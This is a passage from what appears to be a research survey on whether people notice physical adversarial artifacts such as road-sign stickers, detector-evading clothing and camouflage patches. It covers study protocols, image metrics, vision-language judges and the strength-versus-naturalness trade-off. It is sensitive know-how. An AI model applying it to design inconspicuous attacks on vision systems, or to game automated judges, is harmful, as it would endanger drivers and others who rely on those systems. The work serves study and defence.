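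A study costs less if each participant sees many artifacts. This works for search and forced-choice tasks, as long as the analysis accounts for the tendency of one person's answers to be alike. It doesn't work for incidental noticing, because after the first question participants know what to look for. Simons and Chabris put each person in only one condition. Practice at the task can also affect noticing. In one of the umbrella experiments they review, 6 of 28 newcomers (21%) noticed the woman, compared with 48% of people who had already done the task twice without her.

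People who know about one surprise can still miss others. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons recalls a 2010 sequel to the video in which viewers watched for the gorilla and overlooked other unexpected events. A participant who has seen one odd sticker is no longer naive in tests of stickers, but may still be naive in tests of shadows or patterned clothing.

Students may be a tolerable substitute for guards when a study tests whether a busy person notices something. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Näsholm and colleagues mention a study in which experienced basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla, but *The invisible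 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. Students are a poor substitute when the study tests suspicion or action, because guards are taught what to worry about and paid to intervene. If inspectors might learn about adversarial stickers, a further group of participants should see some examples before they search.

### Consent and safety

An incidental task only works if participants don't know its real purpose. Researchers can still get consent for the task itself, have an ethics board approve what they leave out, and explain everything at the end. Participants should then be able to withdraw their answers. *Inception Attacks* (2024) secretly altered what people experienced in virtual reality and told participants that the study was about their experiences in VRChat, a social app. The researchers' ethics board approved the deception, and they kept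 no personal data afterwards. The recruitment notice needs as much care as the questions, since a title like "road sign security study" would reveal the purpose.

A field test on foot can be simple. A researcher walks through a shopping centre in a shirt with an adversarial pattern, and a colleague around the corner stops people who have just passed the researcher, gets their consent and asks them the graded questions. On alternate days the researcher wears an ordinary printed shirt. People who refuse to talk may differ from those who agree, so the colleague should record refusals on both kinds of day. At a guarded building, the management has to agree in advance, and someone on site has to be able to stop the test if a guard reacts with force. The guards' employer should receive only group results, because a guard could otherwise lose his job for failing a test he didn't know he was taking.

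Artifacts that fool cars are too dangerous to test on public roads, and even a sticker that fools no camera could distract a driver. Scrambling the pattern might make it harmless to cars while keeping its look, but nobody can check it against every car that will drive by. A closed test range avoids these risks to the public. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers printed full-sized signs and placed them among clean ones around a closed range in the Negev desert. They were testing a car's sign-reading system, but the same setup would also work for testing whether a driver notices the signs, or for filming what the driver would see.

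### An example protocol

The following protocol is an illustration, and its results are invented. It tests whether drivers notice a 10 cm adversarial sticker on a speed-limit sign more often than an ordinary sticker.

The researchers film three drives on a closed road at 50 km/h in the same light. The sign has the adversarial sticker in one film, a shop-bought sticker of the same size in the same place in another, and no sticker in the third. They recruit 450 licensed drivers from the country that uses these signs and randomly assign 150 to each film. Participants sit 60 cm from a large monitor that shows the film at its true visual angle, so the sticker grows from 1.5 mm to 6 mm on the screen as the car approaches from 40 to 10 metres. They believe the study is about driving decisions, and they press a key whenever they would brake.

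The film ends five seconds after the car passes the sign. Participants then answer these questions, one per page, with no way back:

1. Did you notice anything unusual during the drive?
2. Did you notice anything unusual about a road sign?
3. Was there anything on the speed-limit sign apart from the speed limit?
4. Which of these four stickers, if any, was on the sign? (Two of the four appeared in none of the films.)

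Whenever participants answer yes, they describe what they saw, what they thought it was, and what they would have done about it, if anything. Two assistants who don't know which film each person watched decide whether the description fits. The researchers count only people whose descriptions fit as having noticed, and they report the answers to question 4 separately, corrected for guessing. All participants also give the speed limit they saw, in case the sticker changed how they read the sign.

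Participants now learn for the first time that some stickers are meant to mislead cameras. They search 40 new clips from other drives without feedback. Four clips contain an adversarial sticker, 18 contain an ordinary one and 18 contain none. Researchers calculate d′ from participants' hits and their false alarms on the ordinary stickers. Participants then make 20 forced choices between adversarial and ordinary stickers. The session ends with a full explanation, a question about whether they had guessed the study's purpose, and the chance to withdraw.

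Before collecting data, the researchers write down who they will exclude and what counts as success for the attacker. Here, the attacker succeeds if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in noticing rates (adversarial sticker minus ordinary sticker) lies entirely below 10 percentage points.

Suppose that 18 of 150 people (12%) notice the adversarial sticker, 12 of 150 (8%) notice the ordinary one, and 3 of 150 (2%) describe a sticker on the bare sign. The noticing rates for the two stickers differ by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 11. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that drivers notice the two equally. The adversarial sticker doesn't pass, because the interval includes 10. With about 200 people per group and the same percentages, it would have passed narrowly.

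Suspicion is harder to estimate, because only 18 people noticed the adversarial sticker. If two of them suspected tampering, the true share could be from about 1% to 35%. The researchers could instead show everyone in that group a still picture of the sign after question 4 and ask what they make of it. That would give 150 answers instead of 18, though people who have to look at a sticker may think harder about it than people who happen to see one.

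## Can image metrics or trained models replace human judges?

The protocol in the previous section used 450 drivers to test one sticker. A program searching for an adversarial pattern may try thousands of candidates, too many to run a study on each. Many researchers therefore use a perceptual metric, a formula or trained model that estimates from images how different or unnatural something looks to people. Recently some have also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text.

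Image metrics and trained models cost little to run, and some agree with people well enough to help weed out bad candidates. There is much less evidence that they can replace people, especially for photographs of real objects. Most also estimate how much two pictures differ or how good one picture looks, not how likely someone is to notice an artifact, suspect it or act.

### What does each metric need and measure?

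| Metric | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance, PSNR | The altered picture and an aligned original | The size of the change in pixel values |
| SSIM | The altered picture and an aligned original | Similarity of brightness, contrast and pattern |
| CIEDE2000 | Two colours under known lighting | How different the colours look |
| LPIPS | The altered picture and an aligned original | The difference in a neural network's responses |
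| Saliency map | One picture | Where people will look |
| No-reference quality score | One picture | How good or natural the picture looks |

Most pixel distances are versions of one formula:

‖x − x′‖p = (Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are matching pixel values in the two pictures. With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, known as L2. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and the limit is L∞, the measure used for the 8/255 bound in digital attacks. A related measure, L0, counts how many values changed.

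PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value and n is the number of values. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller change.

Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel photograph shows a plain grey wall, with every pixel at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One altered version adds a black and white patch about 32 pixels across, which covers 2% of the picture and changes each pixel there by 0.5. Another lightens the whole wall by about 0.071.

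Patch: MSE = 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005

Lighter wall: MSE = 0.071² ≈ 0.005

PSNR for both: 10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.005) ≈ 23 dB

Anyone would see the patch, but few people would notice that the wall had become slightly lighter unless they had the original beside it.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

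In each window, μ is the average brightness of a picture, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures, which is high when they have the same pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1.

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

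ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The S terms adjust for how sensitive people are to differences in that part of the colour range, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. A colour difference of 1 is roughly the smallest that people can see between two samples side by side.

These measures disagree about which version of the wall has changed less.

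| Measure | Patch | Lighter wall | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 2% | 100% | Patch |
| Largest change | 0.5 | 0.071 | Lighter wall |
| PSNR | 23 dB | 23 dB | Tie |
| Average SSIM | 0.97 | 0.99 | Lighter wall, narrowly |
| Average CIEDE2000 | 0.7 | 6 | Patch |

A small patch can get a high SSIM for the whole picture, however garish it is. With the 7-pixel-wide windows assumed here, nearly all the windows that touch the patch score close to 0, but they make up only 3% of the total, so the average stays high. Averaging CIEDE2000 over the picture dilutes the patch in the same way. CIEDE2000 also rates the lighter wall as clearly different, because it assumes a side-by-side comparison that a passer-by can't make.

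LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the responses at several layers:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average of ‖w ⊙ (a − b)‖²

Here a and b are the network's responses to the two pictures at the same position, and w is a set of weights, each of which multiplies one of the differences between a and b. The weights in LPIPS were chosen to match people's judgments about which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original.

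Saliency maps and no-reference scores don't require an original image for comparison. But a saliency program, such as the DeepGaze II that Tong and colleagues used, may not predict where a driver searching for a street name will look. Some no-reference scores, such as BRISQUE, compare a picture's statistics with those of ordinary photographs. Others are trained on human ratings, mostly of pictures with blur, noise or compression. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a bizarre sticker could score well on either kind.

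### How well do the formulas match human vision?

A small pixel distance doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people on Prolific to label small pictures of handwritten digits or of objects such as dogs and ships, choosing from ten categories. One group saw untouched pictures, another saw pictures with changes meant to fool only a neural network, and a third saw pictures with changes of about the same size meant to mislead people too. The table gives the share of correct labels.

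| Size of the change | Untouched | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Up to 0.1 per value (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, so the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to what a person will read. Image metrics can also overstate a change. Slightly rotating and shifting a picture of a dog or a horse produced an L2 distance of at least 15.8, far above the 6 in the table, although people would call the two pictures nearly the same.

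SSIM also scored some similar-looking images low and some different-looking ones high. The horse and its rotated copy scored only 0.36. A portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of itself. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers run tests with people as well as using metrics.

They made the misleading pictures specially, so their results don't show that published attacks are easy to see. The pictures were also only 28 or 32 pixels wide, and naming the object in a picture is closer to a test of preserved meaning than of stealth.

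Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested more directly whether metrics predict when people notice a change. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and stopped when they could just see it. The analysis used the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. If a metric matched human vision, it would place all the just-visible versions of a photograph at the same distance from the original. None of the pixel norms did this, and neither did SSIM or a distance based on a neural network's responses.

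The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 steps out of 255 when the values were scattered at random over the cat, but at 37 steps when they were around its eyes. Every Lp pixel norm gives the same value for both changes at any given number of steps, so no choice of p can explain the difference.

People also noticed concentrated changes at a much lower total error. On the panda, they noticed a change to a central box covering 11% of the picture at 6 steps, and a change to the whole picture at 9.5 steps. The mean squared error at which they noticed the change was about 22 times as large for the whole picture as for the box. On the cat, it was about 12 times as large for a box of 101 by 101 pixels as for one of 8 by 12.

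The measurements by Sen and colleagues suggest that people will usually spot a few patches before they spot faint noise across the whole picture, if both changes have the same total squared error. This casts doubt on the argument in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) that patches disrupt a picture less than such noise for the same budget. The argument may hold for the number of pixels affected, and noise may need a larger budget to fool the model.

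Network-based distances can also greatly overstate how visible an adversarial change is, because they are computed from a network's responses, which the change is designed to disturb. On the macaw, just-visible adversarial changes had a median network distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-visible random red dots. LPIPS is one such distance, though its weights may reduce the problem.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had used them. *VisInject* (2026), which studies digital attacks on vision-language models, still lists PSNR and the largest pixel change as "perceptual-stealth measurements".

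### Why are real objects harder to score?

To compute PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for a sticker on a stop sign, a researcher needs a photograph of the same sign without the sticker, taken from the same position in the same light. She can take one beforehand, but the sun may then go behind a cloud or the camera may adjust its exposure. In the grey wall example, a modest change in brightness alone lowered the PSNR to 23 dB. For an adversarial shirt, it isn't clear what the comparison photograph should show. It could be a plain shirt, an ordinary printed shirt or the street with nobody in it.

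Small misalignments also affect image metrics. Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel swaps the black and white. The PSNR falls to 0 dB, the worst possible score, though the two pictures look the same. Real photographs are less extreme, but *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that cropping two pixels and resizing the picture changed SSIM and LPIPS about as much as the paper's adversarial attack did. Software can align two photographs of a flat sign fairly well, but aligning two photographs of a shirt on someone who is walking is much harder.

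Even with perfect alignment, an image distance does not measure whether an object belongs in the scene. Adding an adversarial sticker to a sign will produce about the same distance from the image of the bare sign as adding a shop-bought sticker of similar size and contrast.

*PROVE* (2026) found a related problem in evaluating software that removes objects from pictures. Metrics that compare the result with a reference correlated inconsistently or even negatively with people's judgments. One likely reason is that a background can be convincing without matching the real one pixel by pixel.

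Papers on physical attacks still use such metrics. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents a vehicle patch that imitates textures such as rust, dried mud or urban camouflage. The paper compares the patched area with the surface it covers and reports an SSIM of 0.975, up from 0.946 for an earlier patch, and an LPIPS of 0.065, down from 0.092. These scores are reasonable evidence that the new patch looks more like the original surface, but they don't measure whether a car's owner would be suspicious of mud that had recently appeared.

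A newer approach uses image generators, which have learned what pictures usually look like. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, added noise to pictures and measured the error in the prediction that each of 25 generators uses to remove it. In theory, an unnatural picture should produce larger errors. The test used 568 pairs of pictures, each an original and an edited copy. Some edits turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, and others mirrored shadows, reflections or objects so that the lighting was wrong. People rated every picture for naturalness from 1 to 5.

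The table shows how closely each score tracked the drop in people's ratings from the original to the edited copy. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Score | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| No-reference metrics (median of five) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Metrics with a reference, including SSIM and LPIPS (median of five) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Best image or video generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |

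The generators did very well, but only when Fukiage subtracted the original's error from the copy's. For single pictures, the median correlations were between −0.20 and 0.24, because the errors depended mostly on the scene's content and complexity. Removing an object's shadow could even lower the error while making the scene less natural. So this method also needs an original. And adding a sticker changes the scene's complexity, which these edits deliberately avoided. None of the test pictures contained an adversarial artifact.

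### A test on painted cars

Li and colleagues did test metrics on physical attacks, using the ratings and gaze recordings from their study of simulated cars, described earlier. They made 2,688 pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator. The cars were plain, had a harmless painting, or had one of five adversarial camouflages. The pictures showed each of these seven versions in every combination of two backgrounds, two light levels, eight vertical angles, four horizontal angles and three distances.

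The 126 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. They looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds before rating it. Each person rated 320 pictures, so each picture received about 15 ratings, of which at least ten remained after quality checks.

Cars looked more natural from farther away, from a level viewpoint and in brighter light, but the background made no significant difference. Viewing conditions can change which camouflage looks most natural, as with UPC and AdvCam, so Li and colleagues advise researchers to report naturalness under several conditions.

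People also gave cars lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated and stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers might exploit this by designing patterns that draw the eye away. But it is unclear which causes which, since an odd-looking car may hold people's attention. The participants were also inspecting each picture to rate it, so their gaze doesn't show whether a pedestrian would look at the car at all.

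The team then trained a program, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict the ratings from a single picture. An image-recognition network turns the picture into a list of numbers, f. DPA also learns a list of the same length, z, for each of the five ratings, and calculates how closely f points in the same direction as each one (the cosine similarity). It converts the similarities into probabilities and averages the ratings accordingly:

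p(k) = exp(cos(f, zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, zⱼ))

predicted rating = Σ k × p(k), for k from 1 to 5

DPA is trained to imitate how people rate pictures. Several participants said they had formed a rough idea of what each rating meant and sometimes hesitated between two, and DPA learns to match the spread of people's ratings as well as their average. It is also penalized when the parts of the picture that most affect its prediction differ from the parts people looked at. Other programs, which lacked this penalty, often based their predictions on irrelevant background details.

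The next table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely each method's ordering of the pictures matches the ordering from people's ratings. The middle column gives results for the programs after training on the car ratings. The last column gives the methods' results on 504 photographs of real scenes, which none of the programs had trained on.

| Method | Simulated cars, no training on them | Simulated cars, after training | Real photographs |
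|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | (no training) | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | (no training) | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| BRISQUE | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| HyperIQA, a no-reference network | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | (not tested) | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM was the best of the existing metrics, and Li and colleagues call it a fallback where DPA isn't available. Otherwise, they advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge the naturalness of physical attacks. On the real photographs, LPIPS tended to rank less natural pictures as more natural.

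Most of DPA's advantage comes from the ratings it was trained on. HyperIQA's score rose from 0.16 to 0.73 after training on the same ratings, only slightly below DPA's 0.75. DPA's special design did more to align its attention with people's gaze. The match was far closer than any other program's on the simulated cars and somewhat closer on the real photographs.

The fall from 0.75 to 0.43 matters more to anyone hoping to skip a human study. The Pearson correlation on the real photographs was 0.47, so DPA's predictions accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's average ratings. A researcher could use DPA to discard the worst of a hundred designs, but not to decide which of two good ones looks more natural. All the training pictures showed the same seven versions of a simulated car, so it is uncertain how well DPA would work on shirts, stickers or a new style of camouflage.

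### Do vision-language models agree with people?

A vision-language model can take a single photograph and answer a question about it, such as whether anything on a sign seems out of place. It doesn't need an original image or any alignment, and it has learned from many pictures which objects usually go where. Researchers can also ask it whether something looks suspicious, which none of the formulas measure. These are good reasons to expect it to do better than SSIM, but they don't establish how closely its answers match people's.

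*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked both people and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to rate how natural several attacks looked. The paper's own attack keeps the outline of a familiar logo and changes the colours inside it. People and the model both gave it the highest average rating, in ordinary and in infrared pictures. This is encouraging, but with only a handful of attacks to choose from, a judge answering at random would fairly often pick the same winner. The paper doesn't report whether people and the model agreed about individual pictures, which a researcher would need to know before using the model to choose between two logos.

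Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, used GPT-5 as the only judge, with a five-point scale. Their patches for infrared cameras averaged between 2.25 and 2.37, and three earlier kinds of patch averaged between 2.04 and 2.26. The untouched pictures averaged only 3.26, possibly because infrared pictures look strange to begin with. Including them as a control was useful because it shows that every patch lowered the average by about a point and that the differences between patches were small by comparison. Hu and colleagues call the score a sanity check and leave validation with human judges to later work.

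GPT-5's ratings apply only to what someone monitoring the infrared feed would see, because in the physical test the wearer hid the cold patch from people nearby by covering it with an outer garment.

Automatic judges can agree very closely with people when a question has a known answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a model checked answers to questions about pictures against the correct answers. Its verdicts matched a human's in 99% of 300 cases. Naturalness ratings have no correct answer to check against, so a model may not match people as closely when it judges how natural an object looks.

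### How much depends on the prompt and the model?

Researchers set the judge's standards when they write its instructions. The same practice is common in work on attacks against text models. For example, *SilentStriker* (2025) tells its judge to rate the naturalness of text "as generous as possible" and to give 60 to 80 points out of 100 even to some meaningless sentences, so a 75 from this judge would mean something quite different from a 75 from a strict one.

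*AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses GPT-4 to assign a "Suspicious Score", on which higher numbers mean that a hidden trigger is harder to notice. A model may follow these instructions correctly, but the name suggests the opposite, so both models and readers could easily misread the score. The prompt also combines odd words, fluency, relevance and position in one number, which can't show which of those qualities changed.

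The choice of model also affects the scores. *XSPA* (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini score the same 60 picture captions under the same rubric. GPT-4 gave 3.3 points more on average on a 30-point scale, and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The two models agreed on 93% of yes-or-no verdicts about answers to questions. These are older models and they were judging captions, so newer ones may agree better about artifacts. Still, the results suggest asking judges for choices or comparisons rather than points on a scale, and including benign controls so that a lenient judge is lenient to both the controls and the adversarial objects.

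A researcher can check for such problems by rewording the prompt in several ways, changing the order of the pictures and repeating the test with a model from another company. If the ranking of the artifacts changes, the difference between them is too small for the judge to measure.

Suspicion is also difficult to measure with a model, because the model's knowledge can differ greatly from the observer's. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) uses vision-language models to decide whether a picture contains an adversarial patch, after showing them similar known patches. The model is then like a trained inspector with a book of examples, and it may be a good tool for defenders. A researcher could instruct the model to answer as a driver who has never heard of such patches, but only a comparison with real drivers would show whether its knowledge still affected its answers.

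Asking about a photograph also doesn't reproduce inattention, whether a person or a model answers. The model's answers might help predict P(suspect given notice), but not P(notice).

### Will a judge work on new kinds of artifact?

An overall correlation can hide large differences between types of defect. *Faithful Where You Look* (2026) compared an automatic score for lettering in generated video with human ratings. In its second round, the correlation was 0.82 when wrong letters had replaced the right ones but 0.24 when letters had been erased. Across all items it was 0.76, a figure that depended on how many items of each type the test included. An automatic judge of artifacts might similarly agree with people about garish patches but not about fake rust, and still have a respectable overall correlation.

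An average can also mislead when easy distinctions inflate it. The image generators that Fukiage tested had a median correlation with people of 0.75 across all the faces. Much of this reflected an easy distinction, since the edits look far worse on upright faces than on upside-down ones. After Fukiage removed the average difference between such conditions, the median fell to 0.41. Similarly, a judge could get a high correlation for artifacts by telling plain cars from painted ones, even if it could not tell good camouflage from bad.

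To test whether an automated judge works on unfamiliar types of artifact, researchers can leave out one type while they develop the judge and its prompt, then compare the judge's answers with people's on that type. They should also measure how well two groups of people agree, since they can't expect any judge to match people much better than that.

### Can an artifact fool its judge?

A vision-language judge is itself a vision system, so an adversarial artifact may fool it too. The logos made by Zhang and colleagues targeted models that match pictures to labels. When six vision-language models captioned the same pictures, they included the attacker's chosen object as part of the scene in 30% of cases for ordinary pictures and 41% for infrared ones, on average. A model that misreads what is in a picture can hardly be relied on to judge whether an object belongs there. However, this result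 doesn't show that the logos raised their naturalness ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol, which was not among the six.

The danger grows if the attacker uses the judge's score during the search. *SeamCam* (2026) reports a case from camouflage, where researchers trained image generators to produce well-hidden animals or objects. Scoring the images with a second metric, SeamCam, revealed that the generator trained on an older metric, CamOT, had an inflated CamOT score. SeamCam also agreed more closely with people about which of two pictures hid its subject better. But a generator trained on SeamCam got the best SeamCam score, so that result also needs an independent check.

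Using a judge to pick the best of many candidates exploits the judge's mistakes, even if the candidates weren't trained on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this with attacks that try many prompts to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A single positive verdict from an automatic judge was weak evidence that any of the prompts had worked.

The same arithmetic applies to patches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program generates 1,000 patches and that people would accept 10 of them as ordinary. An automated judge that classifies 90% of each group correctly would accept 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the other 990. Only about 8% of the patches it accepted would look ordinary to people.

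The judge was still useful because it cut the number of patches for people to examine from 1,000 to 108 and lost only one good patch. A second judge that wasn't used in the search could cut the number further, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes. People should then see the remaining patches mixed with ordinary stickers, and the paper should report their answers for the patch the attacker would use.

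## How much attack strength is lost by making an artifact look natural?

A patch that people accept as ordinary is seldom the strongest one a program could have found. Attack strength here means how well an artifact causes the intended error, for example its attack success rate or how far it lowers a detector's average precision. Let S(p) be the strength of a pattern p against one detector, at a fixed size and under fixed viewing conditions. If A is the set of all printable patterns and N contains only those that look natural, then

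max S(p) for p in N ≤ max S(p) for p in A

This holds because every natural pattern is also in A, and removing candidates can't improve the best one. The inequality doesn't give the size of the loss, which would be zero if the strongest pattern happened to look natural.

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect some loss of attack strength. Detectors train on huge collections of photographs, so they have learned to ignore most natural distortions, and the patterns that still fool them tend to look odd. This tendency is plausible, but there are exceptions, such as the shadows Zhong and colleagues used against road-sign classifiers.

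The inequality also applies to the best possible patterns, while papers report the patterns a search found. A new natural-looking artifact may therefore beat an old garish one because its designers had a better search program, covered a larger area, chose a better position or attacked an easier detector. Such a result would not show that an artifact can be made to look natural without losing attack strength.

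### A dog on a T-shirt

Hu, Kung and colleagues made patches that look like dogs using BigGAN, a model that generates images from 120 numbers. The attack could therefore adjust only those 120 numbers, compared with 49,152 pixel values in an unrestricted patch of the same resolution. They compared the dog patches with the brightly patterned patch by Thys and colleagues, the UPC camouflage and a plain grey square. The table gives each detector's average precision on photographs of pedestrians, where 100% is its performance without a patch and a lower number means a stronger attack.

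| Detector | Grey square | UPC | Dog patch made for this detector | Patch by Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 73% | 49% | 12% | 2% |
| YOLOv3 | 74% | 54% | 35% | 23% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 68% | 64% | 10% | 9% |
| YOLOv4 | 67% | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 65% | 58% | 9% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 62% | 42% | 39% |

The unrestricted patch was strongest every time, by 1 to 12 points. The grey square measures the effect of covering part of the body. After subtracting that effect, the dog patches kept between 76% and 98% of the unrestricted patch's strength.

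That probably understates the loss of attack strength. Each dog patch was tested on the detector it was made for, but the unrestricted patch was a single design computed against YOLO. The dog patches' results also varied with their random starting points. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports three patches made for YOLOv4-tiny from different starting points, including the one in the table. Their average was 15%, compared with 9% for the one in the table, and using the average would roughly double the gap to the unrestricted patch.

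The choice of natural picture mattered even more. A peacock made for YOLOv4-tiny left the detector's average precision at 25%, and cartoon faces from another generator left it at 34 to 40%. No single figure therefore describes how much attack strength is lost by looking natural. A designer who insists on a particular picture may lose several times as much as one who will accept any picture that looks ordinary.

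To measure naturalness, Hu, Kung and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each, who voted for the patches that looked natural. In the first, two of the team's dog patches got 67% and 75% of the possible votes, compared with 8% for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 50% for one by another team. The gap between 50% and 67% is four people. The second survey mixed generated patches with real pictures, and a real dog got 100% while a generated one got 62.5%. With 24 voters, the true share for the generated dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 81%. The voters saw the pictures on their own, not on a shirt.

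The same team also measured several points on the trade-off, which few others have done. Their program has a setting, τ, that limits how far any of the 120 numbers can move from zero. The pictures look less typical as the numbers move further from zero. The team made five patches with different limits and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The less natural a patch looked, the stronger its attack. But rankings only give an order, so they don't show how much less natural one patch looked than the next.

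In the physical test, a person wore a T-shirt printed with the dog patch about two metres from the camera, next to someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person wearing the patch 24 to 38% of the time in three indoor settings and 43 to 44% in two outdoor ones. These results show that a fairly natural patch can work on cloth. They don't show how much attack strength is lost in the physical world by making the patch look natural, because nobody wore an unrestricted patch for comparison.

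The loss of attack strength may well be greater when the patch must also withstand physical changes. When the researchers tried to make the dog patch withstand rotation, creasing, blur and other changes all at once, the detector still scored 60%. They suspect that the generator's range of pictures is too small to include one that works under all of these changes. An unrestricted patch would also have lost strength, but it can be adjusted in far more ways.

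### Camouflage trousers

In the next example, the natural-looking artifact was also the strongest. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) covered T-shirts and trousers with AdvCaT, a pattern that resembles the pixelated camouflage many people already wear.

In the AdvCaT study, 93 people aged 18 to 57 rated pictures of the same T-shirt in eight different patterns, from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT averaged 4.89, significantly higher than each of the five other adversarial patterns. The two common textures averaged 6.08 and 5.05. The paper describes AdvCaT as close to both, which is accurate for the second but an overstatement for the first, which scored 1.19 points higher.

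The detector results depend on what counts as hiding. A detector may miss the whole person but still draw a "person" box around, say, a leg. Researchers score each box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and they ignore boxes that score below some threshold, often 0.5. Hu, Chu and colleagues argue that this overstates the success of some attacks, because a badly fitting box is still strong evidence that the detector found someone. The table shows attack success against Faster R-CNN in simulated scenes, averaged over 37 viewing angles.

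| Pattern | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1% | 1% |
| 2021 natural patch, tiled | 67% | 44% |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues, tiled | 86% | 72% |
| AdvTexture, a conspicuous repeating pattern | 100% | 22% |
| AdvCaT | 99.5% | 99% |

The conspicuous AdvTexture narrowly outperforms the natural-looking AdvCaT at the usual threshold, but AdvCaT leads by 77 points at the stricter one. The stricter threshold is more relevant to a camera that raises an alarm whenever it detects any part of a person.

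These results are consistent with the inequality. AdvCaT had a 3D model of a clothed body to work with, so its program could optimise the whole outfit for every angle. The patches came from methods designed for the front of a shirt, and the researchers repeated them across the clothes because a single patch fails when the wearer turns. An unrestricted pattern made with the AdvCaT program would presumably be at least as strong as AdvCaT. One of the program's settings controls how much of the pattern's randomness it may replace with its own choices, and attack success rose as this setting was increased, which suggests the same. At the maximum the pattern "looked somehow strange", so the team chose 0.7 by eye. The 93 participants rated only one AdvCaT shirt, so there are no human ratings of how naturalness changes with the setting.

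The two tiled patches give a more direct estimate of the lost attack strength, since both went through the same treatment. The natural one did 19 points worse at one threshold and 29 at the other. In the 2021 test on photographs, the gap between the same two methods on Faster R-CNN was only 3 points of average precision. Tiling also spoils the stealth of a picture patch, since, as the researchers remark, one dog's head on a T-shirt is natural but a shirt covered in them looks weird.

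Three actors then wore real clothes and turned slowly in front of a camera three metres away, indoors and outdoors. AdvCaT hid them from Faster R-CNN in 86% of 192 frames, while ordinary random camouflage hid them in none. A third outfit, with a pattern computed without simulating how cloth moves, hid them in 19%. The physical test again included no conspicuous attack for comparison.

### Results since 2023

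Hu, Kung and colleagues expected better image generators to make patches look more realistic. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used one such generator, a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The paper reports patches that look more natural than those from similar methods, with comparable attack performance. If both results are right, the method improved the trade-off by gaining naturalness at about the same strength. But comparing natural patches with each other doesn't show how much strength they all lose by looking natural.

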